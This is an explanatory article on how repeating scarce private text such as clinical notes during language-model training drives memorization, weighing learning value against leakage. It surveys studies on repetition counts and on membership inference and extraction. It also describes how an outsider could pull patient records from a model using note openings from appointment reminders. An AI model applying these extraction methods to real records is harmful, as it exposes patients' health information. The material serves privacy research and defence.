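# Memorization of scarce private text repeated in language model training

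## Background: scarce private text and what it means for a model to memorize it

A language model memorizes training text when it retains particular passages or facts that someone can later recover from the model. This matters most when the text is private. Hospitals, law firms and software companies hold text from which a model could learn their domain, but each has little compared with the web, so developers train on it several times. This repetition helps the model learn the domain but also makes it more likely to reproduce an individual record.

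Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, continued training Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, on 378,035 notes from 192 small family practices in 44 US states. The notes covered 26,948 patients from 2019 to 2025, and the team left in names and dates of birth to measure what would leak. Training made three passes over the whole collection. The resulting model could write a plausible primary-care note and, given the right opening, reproduce long stretches of a real patient's note.

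### Tokens, training and adaptation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The family-practice notes average about 2,645 tokens each and total roughly one billion. At each position in a training text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A token's loss is about 0.7 if the model gave it probability 0.5, about 4.6 at probability 0.01, and almost zero near certainty. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. It doesn't distinguish between a loss that falls because the model has learned a regularity of medical English and one that falls because the model has stored how one patient's note continues. One full pass over the corpus is an epoch.

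Pretraining is next-token training on a very large general corpus, mostly web pages and books. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of memorization in general-purpose models, lists two further stages in making a chat model: supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning from human ratings of the model's answers. Continued pretraining resumes next-token training of an existing general model on raw text from one domain. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) call this a standard route for domain adaptation and use it to adapt models to German medicine.

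Privacy researchers often call any training after the initial pretraining "fine-tuning". For example, *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models on whole student essays with the next-token objective, which is continued pretraining. The distinction matters for privacy because the loss covers different tokens. In continued pretraining, every token is a prediction target, including each name and phone number, while in supervised fine-tuning the loss usually covers only the response.

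### What a clinical note contains

The family-practice notes follow a common template known as SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan). Details of the visit come first, then the chief complaint, then a narrative called the history of present illness, and after that a checklist of symptoms by body system, past history, medications, examination findings and a plan. Here is a short invented note of this kind, about an invented patient:

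> Visit date: 14 March 2025. Provider: Dr. Peter Anstey. Location: Harrow Lane Family Practice.
>
> Patient: Ruth Dallimore, born 2 June 1971.
>
> Chief complaint: numb left hand.
>
> History of present illness: Ms. Dallimore, a church organist, fell from a ladder in February and has had numbness in two fingers since. She has taken lithium for bipolar disorder since 2009.
>
> Review of systems: Negative for fever, cough, chest pain and shortness of breath.
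>
> Plan: Nerve conduction study. Check lithium level. Return in four weeks.

Protected health information (PHI) is health information about an identifiable person, and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) prohibits its unauthorized disclosure. Most of this note is PHI. Deleting the name would only partly hide the person's identity, since a town probably has few church organists who fell from a ladder that February.

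The note also contains text of very different sensitivity. The review-of-systems line is templated text that recurs in thousands of patients' notes and reveals little about any of them. The lithium sentence is the kind that clinicians paste from one visit's note into the next, a habit called copy-forward. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (Golan Hashiloni, Kasabe Nokai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as common practice in the outpatient clinics of the Tel Aviv Sourasky Medical Center, and its training corpus came from emergency and internal medicine departments partly because their records contained less copying. Patients in the family-practice collection have 14 notes on average, so if all 14 of Ms. Dallimore's carried the lithium sentence, three epochs would train the model on it 42 times.

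### Why such text is scarce, and why web text does not replace it

Legal and consent requirements both contribute to the scarcity. Ronaghi and colleagues worked under a data use agreement, with an ethics board's approval and a waiver of patient consent, and no clinical text left their secure computing environment. Records also sit in separate institutions that rarely pool them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* that privacy concerns confine most clinical pretraining to a small set of public corpora.

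Their own institution, the New York hospital group NYU Langone Health, has about as much text as any single health system. Its notes from 2003 to 2023 come to 60 billion words, or 80 billion tokens. The team used them to train the Lang1 family of models from scratch, but still mixed in about eight times as much web text. Most institutions have far fewer notes. Zhou, Bitterman and colleagues, in *Considerations for health care institutions training large language models*, estimate that training a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch takes around 800 GB of health-record text and $127,000, and a 65-billion-parameter model takes 4,000 GB and $3 million. Continued pretraining of an existing 65-billion-parameter model on 500 GB would cost about $400,000, which they still expect to be out of reach for many institutions.

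Scarce private text matters mainly if it teaches a model things that general text does not. Jiang and colleagues tested this on five prediction tasks, including readmission within 30 days, length of stay and denial of insurance claims. They scored models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. After fine-tuning on labelled examples, the one-billion-parameter Lang1 averaged 85.2%, against 72.4% for a general model of similar size. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 also scored 17.9 percentage points higher than a version of that general model further pretrained on published biomedical text. The exception was death in hospital, where a large general model with no fine-tuning reached 94.2%, close to Lang1's 95.9%. The team suspects that published case reports already cover the signs of impending death well.

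These tests come mostly from the hospital group whose notes trained Lang1, which favors it, but its advantage over the general model held on readmission data from a Boston hospital. Pretraining on notes alone did not produce the predictions, since Lang1 scored near chance before fine-tuning.

Developers working with legal files, proprietary code or smaller languages also have little text to train on, and some face two shortages at once. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a Japanese study, used 0.56 GB of medical text and set a maximum of 60 epochs over it.

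### What it means to memorize a note

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, call a training passage memorized when the model gives it a probability so unusually high that it indicates the parameters encode something about that passage. The usual test for this is to prompt the model with k tokens of training text and check whether it produces the exact text that follows. If it does, the passage is k-memorized, or extractable with k tokens of context. Most researchers use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024). The first 50 tokens or so of the invented note run from the visit date to "numb left hand". If a model prompted with them continues, word for word, with the organist and the ladder, it has memorized the passage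 verbatim.

Some researchers measure memorization token by token instead. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, treat a token as exactly memorized if it is the model's most probable guess given the true text before it. This takes little compute, but as they acknowledge, it is the same as measuring accuracy. It would count "breath" after "shortness of", which a model could predict without having memorized the text.

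Exact matching misses a good deal of memorization. A model might write the visit date as 3/14/2025 and change "Ms. Dallimore" to "the patient", and a human reader would still recognize the note. Near-verbatim tests therefore tolerate small differences. Cooper and colleagues, for example, allow up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. Semantic memorization also includes cases where the model reproduces the meaning of a text but little of its wording. If the model, prompted with Ms. Dallimore's name and birth date, writes "long-standing bipolar illness, stable on medication", it discloses the most sensitive fact in the note while copying almost none of the text.

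Any of these tests can also give a false positive, because a good model can predict some text it never trained on. Cooper and colleagues therefore run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have trained on. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff of a model called OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictability. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. In clinical text, a model that had never trained on Ms. Dallimore's records could easily produce the review-of-systems line in the invented note. For diagnoses, Ronaghi and colleagues make the equivalent check by comparing patients in the training set with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes.

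In membership inference, the attacker already holds a candidate record and only wants to know whether it was in the training data. Suppose an insurer has a copy of the invented note and finds that the model gives it a suspiciously high probability. The insurer learns that the note was in the corpus, and this alone can be sensitive. Ronaghi and colleagues restricted their corpus to patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, abortion and bipolar disorder, so knowing that a patient's note was in it reveals that the patient had at least one of the six.

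Extraction means recovering training text or facts by prompting a model, and in the strict sense it is done by an outsider. Satvaty and colleagues separate *extractable* memorization, where the attacker has no access to the training data, from *discoverable* memorization, where the tester prompts with the training text itself. Tests of discoverable memorization normally overstate what an outsider could extract. The gap is smaller for clinical notes, because a note opens with the patient's name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice, all of which are printed on an appointment reminder. Someone who has never seen the note can therefore type its beginning, and Ronaghi and colleagues found that prompting with such openings extracted far more than prompting with demographic facts.

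An attacker must also be able to extract a passage in a realistic number of attempts. If a passage has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. At p = 10⁻²¹, the same chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which is infeasible. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by their matched test, but that 100,000 attempts per passage would recover only 12.3% of it verbatim. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorized the text.

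### Memorizing and overfitting

A model overfits when further training lowers its loss on the training text but raises its loss on held-out text, the validation loss. A common view, which appears in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), is that memorization occurs when a model overfits. If overfitting were the only cause, a developer could prevent memorization by stopping training when validation loss reaches its minimum.

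Tirumala and colleagues found that, among models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones had generally memorized more before validation loss began to rise. Because they measure memorization by accuracy, part of that difference is probably better prediction. The evidence from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues is firmer, because they compare sensitive details from the training data with similar details that the model never trained on. The two were distinguishable even at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and memorization kept rising until the model had trained for roughly ten times as many epochs. Stopping early helped least with rare details that are hard to predict.

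Validation loss is averaged over the records of people outside the training set, so it falls as the model learns the general form of a primary-care note. Over the same training passes, the probability the model gives to "1971" after "Ruth Dallimore, born 2 June" can climb from about one in a hundred to near certainty. Validation loss does not reflect this change because no held-out note contains her birth date.

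The gap between held-out loss and training loss is more informative. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prove that this gap equals, on average, how much lower a model's loss is on its own training text than the loss of a twin trained on the other half of the data. The gap can widen while validation loss is still falling. Ronaghi and colleagues report leakage from the family-practice model only after the third and final epoch, so it is unknown when memorization began.

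Developers have several ways to limit memorization. Deduplication removes repeated documents or passages from a corpus before training. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit, given by two numbers, ε and δ, on how much one unit of training data (a token sequence, a note or all of a patient's records) can change the trained model. Federated training lets several institutions train one model by exchanging model updates instead of records, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that the parameters still contain whatever the model has memorized.

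## How many times a scarce corpus is repeated, and what the repetition buys

Developers usually set the number of passes over a scarce corpus indirectly, by choosing what share of the training run it should fill. The number of passes then follows from that share, the length of the run and the size of the corpus.

### The repetition formula

Suppose a run contains D_total training tokens and the scarce corpus contains D_target unique tokens. If the developer gives the corpus a mixture weight of h, the run draws h × D_total tokens from it. Dividing by the size of the corpus gives the repetition factor:

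r = h × D_total / D_target

Suppose a hospital has one billion tokens of notes, roughly the size of the family-practice collection, and the training run is 500 billion tokens. At a weight of 2%, the run draws 10 billion tokens from the notes, so r = 10. At 4%, r = 20. A developer who pooled the notes with the web text would give them a weight of 0.2% and pass over them once. Any repetition beyond that comes from upsampling, which means giving a corpus more weight than its share of the pooled text.

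The same weight can produce very different amounts of repetition. If the developer keeps the notes at 2% but doubles the run to a trillion tokens, r doubles to 20. If the notes came from a smaller hospital and totaled only 100 million tokens, r would be 100 at 2% of the original run.

The repetition factor is also only an average. At r = 10, the lithium sentence in Ms. Dallimore's 14 notes would come up 140 times. Some training pipelines draw documents at random instead of finishing one pass before starting the next, so the counts vary more. At r = 10, about one document in twenty would then come up 16 times or more.

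Developers upsample a scarce corpus mainly to counter dilution. They train larger models on more tokens, and the supply of web text can grow to match but a specialist corpus cannot, so its share of the mixture shrinks (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*). That paper cites *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that a model can fail to learn a knowledge-dense domain whose share stays below a critical level, even with further training. In the 2025 experiments, the dense corpus held less than a billion tokens and the web text more than a trillion, and the team repeated the corpus as many times as its assigned share of the mixture required.

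### From GPT-3 to the four-pass rule

Upsampling is an old practice. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the training mixture of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Wikipedia made up 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens available, or 0.6%, but received a weight of 3% in a 300-billion-token run. With these rounded figures, the formula gives three passes over Wikipedia; the team reports 3.4. The same run covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. Brown and colleagues accepted "a small amount of overfitting" to get better data.

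In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how such repetition affects model performance. They trained about 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters on web text, comparing runs of equal length that used different amounts of unique text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. Scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant difference up to about four passes. Further passes helped until about the sixteenth, with diminishing returns. In some much longer runs, the loss rose midway through training.

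Four passes became a common rule of thumb. But Muennighoff and colleagues repeated their entire corpus, so their models received no new text after the first pass. A hospital that mixes its notes into web text can repeat the notes while the model still receives new web text.

### More passes when the rest of the text is fresh

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied that position directly in more than 2,000 training runs, using models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The researchers mixed an artificially limited scarce corpus with English web text that never repeated. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers or a high-quality slice of the web. For each combination of model and German corpus size, from 50 million to one billion tokens, they tried many mixture weights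 and measured the loss on held-out German.

At high weights, the loss on held-out text fell and then rose. The turning point depended on r, the number of passes over the scarce corpus, and not on the weight itself, so a weight that was harmless with a large corpus was harmful with a small one. The best r grew with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20 passes, far above the four-pass rule. Sedova and colleagues attribute the difference to the web text, which keeps supplying new material and so limits overfitting to the scarce corpus.

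The German results show that the weight alone can be misleading. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. But the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both weights amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text.

Larger models overfitted sooner. With 100 million tokens of German at a weight of 20%, the loss of the larger models eventually rose while the smallest were still improving or had levelled off. But the larger models reached a lower loss first, and with the best available mixture they did better at every length of run. A developer who cares only about loss will therefore choose the larger model and watch the number of passes more closely. The team attributes the earlier overfitting to larger models memorizing more easily, but did not test whether anyone could recover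 the text.

Repetition did not make up for missing text. Models trained on 60 billion tokens of German, enough to avoid any repetition, kept improving in loss after the models with small corpora had levelled off. On German versions of seven standard benchmarks, the 539-million-parameter model averaged 38.8% with 50 million unique tokens and 42.6% with one billion, each at its best mixture. The extra German weight lowered English scores, with the smallest model's average on the English versions falling from 43.7% to 39.7% over the same range.

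In many domains, the size of the scarce corpus is partly a choice, because the developer decides which documents belong in it. Sedova and colleagues tested this choice by scoring web documents for quality. The best 1% contained 26 million tokens, so training had to repeat them many times. After 30 billion training tokens, a model using this slice had a loss of 2.80 on held-out high-quality text. A model using the much larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which excluded the best documents, had a loss of 2.33. It gave the typical next token a probability of about 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the first model. When the team cut all the bands to the same size, the model trained on the best documents did better, so the broader band's advantage came from its size. That advantage also faded once every band was large enough to need little repetition.

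By analogy, a hospital that wants a cardiology model might do better to add notes from neighboring departments than to make more passes over the cardiology notes. That would repeat each patient's notes fewer times but put more patients' records into training.

### What each further pass is worth

To predict the best mixture without trying them all, Sedova and colleagues convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. They count a corpus after r passes as D_target × (1 + ρ(r)) tokens, where

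ρ(r) = r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

The first pass counts in full. Each later pass counts for slightly less than the one before, because the model has already learned some of what the text contains. The constant r₁ sets how quickly the value declines. When r is small compared with r₁, ρ(r), the combined value of the later passes, is close to r − 1, and repeated text is worth nearly as much as new text. When r is very large, ρ(r) levels off at r₁, so no number of passes can make the corpus worth more than 1 + r₁ fresh corpora of the same size.

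The team fits r₁ separately for each model size and type of text. The example here uses 15.4, which Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to an equivalent formula, although their value comes from training without fresh text. At 20 passes, (r − 1)/r₁ is 19/15.4, or 1.23, and e^(−1.23) is about 0.29. So ρ is 15.4 × 0.71, or 10.9, and the 20 passes are worth about 11.9 fresh ones. With r₁ = 10, they would be worth 9.5. The table uses 15.4 and also gives the repeat count for a sentence that clinicians have pasted into 14 notes.

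| Passes (r) | Equivalent fresh passes | Added by the last pass | Repeat count of a sentence in 14 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 | 56 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 | 140 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 0.30 | 280 |

Each extra pass over the corpus exposes every record one more time but adds less learning value than the pass before. Doubling the passes from 10 to 20 doubles the exposure but raises the corpus's learning value, or effective data, by only about half. In the law that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, the part of the loss that more data can remove is inversely proportional to effective data raised to the power 0.35, so the same doubling would reduce that part by only about 14%.

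Sedova and colleagues then add the web text, which counts in full because it never repeats:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_target × (1 + ρ(r))

τ is the value of a token from the scarce corpus relative to a web token. The predicted loss on the scarce domain is E + A / D_eff^α + γh, where E is the loss that no amount of data removes, A and α describe how fast data lowers the loss, and γh is a penalty that grows with the mixture weight h. A developer can try different values of h and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

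To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first half of each training run and predicted the second half. A developer who relied on these predictions would have wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with 88% for a formula that treated repeated text as new. A version that also accounts for model size did less well on a model larger than any it was fitted to, wasting 58% of the tokens for German and 24% for mathematics. The team acknowledges that it is unknown whether the formula extends to models with several billion parameters, and hospitals would normally adapt models at least that large.

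### Why other studies find fewer useful passes

The range of 15 to 20 does not hold for every corpus. Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text one to seven times and filled the rest of each run with unrepeated web text. Medical text reached its lowest held-out loss after three or four passes, the fewest of the four domains, and mathematics after five or six. When the team kept the medical share of the run constant but replaced unique text with repeated text, the loss rose.

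Part of the gap probably comes from the size of the corpus relative to the run. Unique specialist text made up 2.5% to 10% of each run in the experiments of Li and colleagues, while the smallest German corpus of Sedova and colleagues made up 0.5% or less. In a separate test with two scarce domains, Sedova and colleagues found a best r of about 30 for their smallest corpora and below 7 for their largest. Li and colleagues saw almost no effect of corpus size, but they tested a much narrower range. The hospital's billion tokens make up 0.2% of a 500-billion-token run, which is closer to the German experiments.

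The number of useful passes also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Li and colleagues found that lowering the rate early in training made the loss rise after fewer passes, and that a constant rate allowed the most repetition before the loss rose. They suggest that a low rate lets the model fit repeated samples more closely. Sedova and colleagues used a constant rate, so a developer who lowers the rate during training, as many do, should expect fewer useful passes than that study reports.

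If the length of the run stays fixed, larger models do best with fewer passes, but Li and colleagues found that the best r rose slightly when they lengthened the run in proportion to the model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) gave 100 million tokens of specialist text a weight of 80% and varied r by changing the length of the run. At 520 million parameters, the best r they measured was 8 for PubMed, a collection of biomedical literature, and 12 for Caselaw, a legal corpus. Reusing the r that worked best at 80 million parameters raised the loss by 0.85 on PubMed and 2.49 on Caselaw. An increase of 2.49 divides the typical next token's probability by about 12.

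None of these teams used clinical notes. The medical text of Li and colleagues covers biomedical knowledge, clinical topics and health education. Across their domains, repetition helped more where the loss was lower (correlation −0.94), which suggests that notes might tolerate more passes, because templated text lowers their average loss. A developer following this pattern could therefore choose a high r and also repeat names, dates and histories that are much harder to predict.

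### Pilot runs with the wrong repetition

Developers usually tune the data mixture on short training runs because full runs are expensive. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* why this goes wrong when one source is scarce. They mixed web text with either PubMed abstracts or WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles, and trained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters. Each specialist corpus held about 120 million tokens, and the full run used about 3.8 billion.

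A pilot one-sixteenth as long as the full run could make only two passes over WikiText, even with no web text in the mixture. No model in the pilot could overfit, and the results pointed to training the 1.17-billion-parameter model on WikiText alone. In the full run, that mixture would have meant 32 passes, but the best WikiText weight was 15%, or about five passes.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce corpus by the same factor as the run. With one-sixteenth of both the documents and the tokens, each weight produces the same r as in the full run. The error in the predicted share of web text then fell from 0.85 to 0.10 on WikiText, and from 0.70 to 0.15 on PubMed. Ordinary pilots matched that accuracy only after several runs of increasing length, which together used 19% to 94% of the full run's tokens. The method failed for the 30-million-parameter model, whose best r was about 24, because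 the reduced corpus had too little unique text.

The evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues ran most configurations once, used only English text and judged mixtures by loss on the specialist text alone. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

The mismatch also affects privacy testing, which the team does not discuss. In the hospital example, a pilot one-sixteenth as long as the full run, at a weight of 2%, would cover about 60% of the notes once. A leakage test on that pilot would examine a model trained on most notes at most once, while the full run would repeat every note ten times.

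### Spacing between passes

The number of passes may matter less if they are far apart. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how quickly a 100-million-parameter model forgets. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of web text without repetition. At various points from 20 billion tokens to 500 billion, they compared its loss on text from earlier in training with its loss on text it had never trained on. The advantage for earlier text was largest about 0.15 billion tokens back and mostly disappeared between one and five billion tokens back. The curve looked the same at every point.

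The team then varied the interval between passes over 0.8 billion tokens of mathematical solutions by adding more or less web text. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems peaked at about 30 passes when the interval was 0.85 billion tokens, and at about 175 when it was 1.6 billion. Doubling the interval again made little difference. The team warns that the interval and the mixture changed together, so their effects are hard to separate, and that it tested only one domain and one model size. It expects larger models to forget more slowly.

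In a mixed run, the interval between passes is D_target / h. For the hospital's notes at 2%, that is 50 billion tokens, far longer than this small model retained anything measurable on average. A developer who trained on the same billion tokens alone would return to each note after one billion. Copy-forward also shortens the interval. Even in the mixed run, a sentence with 14 copies scattered through the notes would come up about every 3.6 billion tokens.

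However, a long interval is not a privacy safeguard. Zuo and colleagues say they measure whether a model retains what it learned, not whether it can reproduce training text. Their measurements are averages, like validation loss, so they can miss a single memorized birth date.

### What held-out loss leaves out

These teams chose r by loss on held-out text or by scores on test problems, and none of them tested whether a model would reproduce a training passage when prompted. A "useful" pass is therefore one that helps the model predict text from the same domain. A finding that 15 to 20 passes are useful does not show that a record repeated 20 times is safe from extraction, which depends on how often the model is trained on each passage. A developer following these methods would stop at the lowest validation loss, where Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could already detect memorized details.

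Developers may have reason to repeat data even more in supervised fine-tuning. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on worked reasoning examples, keeping the number of training steps fixed. One model, Olmo3-7B, scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on mathematics and science tests after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200. Scores kept improving until the model could predict almost every token of its training responses, and loss on held-out examples was still rising at that point. The smallest model did best after 8 passes and got worse with many more.

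The team recommends using accuracy on the training responses to decide when to stop training. In the runs with the most repetition, this accuracy reached 100%. At that level, a model that always picks its most probable token will reproduce most or all of a training response when given the original prompt. These examples were synthetic, so nobody's privacy was at stake. If clinicians had written them from real patients' charts, the model would have memorized the charts' contents word for word by the recommended stopping point.

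## How repetition turns into memorization

Each time training reaches a passage, it adjusts the model's parameters to make that passage more probable. Later steps on other text change the same parameters and undo part of the adjustment. If the passage appears again before the effect has worn off, the next adjustment builds on what is left. The model can reproduce the passage once enough of this effect has accumulated.

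A simplified calculation shows how much it matters that training between passes undoes some of what the model learned. Suppose the model gives "1971" a probability of 1% after "Ruth Dallimore, born 2 June", and each pass over her note multiplies the odds of "1971" by 7.4. If the training between passes removes half of the accumulated gain in log-odds, the probability after the tenth pass is about 35%, and further passes barely raise it. If it removes only a fifth, ten passes bring the probability to about 99%. Real training is less regular, but model size, learning rate and the spacing of the passes all affect how much a pass adds or how much of that gain remains.

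### Copies in web text

Earlier work had shown the effect for specific training examples. In 2022, two studies measured it on web passages that happened to occur different numbers of times in a training corpus. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested four GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters. They prompted each model with text from its training corpus, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile, and checked whether it produced exactly the next 50 tokens. They grouped the passages by number of copies, from 2 to 900, with 1,000 passages in each group.

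The share of extractable passages grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The models reproduced only a small share of the passages that had just a few copies. Longer prompts made extraction more likely. The largest model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. To check that the models were not just predicting easy text, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6%, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The sample contained far more duplicated text than the corpus as a whole, so these percentages show the trend better than the overall level of risk.

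*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a controlled setting with ordinary left-to-right training, extraction of repeated book excerpts grew logarithmically with the number of repetitions and then levelled off.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models without prompting them with training text. They counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in the output. A sequence with 10 copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. If output frequency were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared 10 times as often.

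The two results are consistent because they measure different things. The share of passages that a well-chosen prompt can extract cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off. The rate at which a model produces a passage unprompted starts close to zero, so it can grow a thousandfold.

Both comparisons have a weakness, since passages with many copies on the web are often advertisements or other standard wording, which is easier for a model to learn. One of the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues avoids this by keeping the text the same and varying the number of epochs. Doubling the epochs for a 117-million-parameter model roughly tripled the rate at which it produced training sequences, whether they had few copies or many. If the same held for the hospital's notes, going from 10 passes to 20 would roughly triple the verbatim output while raising the learning value of the corpus by about half.

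### Hubble: texts inserted a known number of times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, randomly assigned how often each text would appear, so that differences between passages would not be mistaken for effects of repetition. They pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of deduplicated web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model on the web text alone and a second model on the same text with insertions. The inserted texts included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. Most kinds of text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and those with zero copies served as the control. The team also removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that the counts would be accurate. The inserted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus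 and 0.016% of the larger one.

Of these texts, the biographies are the most like a clinical note. They describe invented people in a fixed template that gives nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and a long identification code. The team tried to recover one detail at a time, with attackers who knew anything from only the person's name to the rest of the biography. In some tests the model chose among 10 candidate answers, or 15 for email addresses, and in others it wrote the answer itself.

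For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, attackers who knew most of the biography had close to 100% accuracy at just 16 copies, but accuracy was considerably lower when they knew only the name. The standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, could often guess a nationality from a name, so some of the correct name-only answers reflect general knowledge.

Some details were also easier to recover than others. The model could produce email addresses under every kind of prompt. It could produce the identification code when given all the text before it, but when given only the name it continued with a generic statement. If the attacker skipped the text in between, most details were harder to extract the later they came in the biography. For a clinical note, someone with an appointment reminder would fall between having only the name and having all the preceding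 text, because the reminder gives the opening of the note but not the sentences that lead up to the diagnosis.

The membership inference results show how the risk grows with the number of copies. The attack uses only the model's loss on a text. Scores are AUROC, so 50% is equivalent to random guessing. All four columns are for models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model |
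|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 53.8% | 52.0% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 55.7% | 65.2% | 50.4% | 55.6% |
| 16 | 69.6% | 89.7% | 55.2% | 73.2% |
| 64 | 92.8% | 100% | 73.0% | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |

With one copy, the attacks do little better than chance. Over ten passes, the model sees a note that occurs once in the hospital's corpus ten times, which would put it between the rows for 4 and 16 copies. It sees the lithium sentence, which appears in 14 notes, 140 times, which would put it between the rows for 64 and 256. The comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues repeated whole documents, while the lithium sentence has different text around it in each note.

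The point at which memorization becomes detectable also depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on texts with 4 copies, but its ability to continue them word for word did not differ from the control until there were 16 copies. A developer who tests only for verbatim copying could therefore miss the memorization of notes repeated four times.

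### Dilution when the mixture weight stays fixed

When a text was repeated the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the whole corpus. They advise developers to dilute sensitive text by training on more data.

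Their experiment kept the number of copies fixed while the corpus grew. Upsampling at a fixed mixture weight repeats the text more as the run gets longer, so the conclusions here about a scarce corpus are inferences they did not test. If the hospital keeps its notes at a mixture weight of 2% and doubles the run, training makes 20 passes over them instead of 10, at the same interval. The notes still make up the same share of the training data, so if relative frequency determines the risk, the risk stays about the same. If the total number of passes also matters, as the epoch experiment by Kandpal and colleagues suggests, the risk rises.

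To get the protection that Wei and colleagues describe, the hospital would have to keep r at 10 by lowering the weight as the run grows. But developers upsample because a domain is harder for the model to learn when its share of the mixture shrinks, so the dilution that protects a patient's record also makes the notes less useful as training data.

### Early and late placement

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models in which the inserted texts appeared during only part of the run. When the insertions came in the first quarter, their tests found no memorization in the final model. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than a model that had received the same copies throughout training. In checkpoints saved during training, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one and then declined. The team therefore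 also advises placing sensitive text early in training.

A hospital usually cannot follow this advice, because continued pretraining puts its notes after everything else. A developer who trains from scratch could, but to make the same ten passes over the notes in the first 125 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token run, they would have to raise the notes' weight in that quarter from 2% to 8%. The interval between passes would shrink from 50 billion tokens to 12.5 billion. The model might also forget some of the medicine it had learned as it trained on the later web text, but the timing experiments did not test this.

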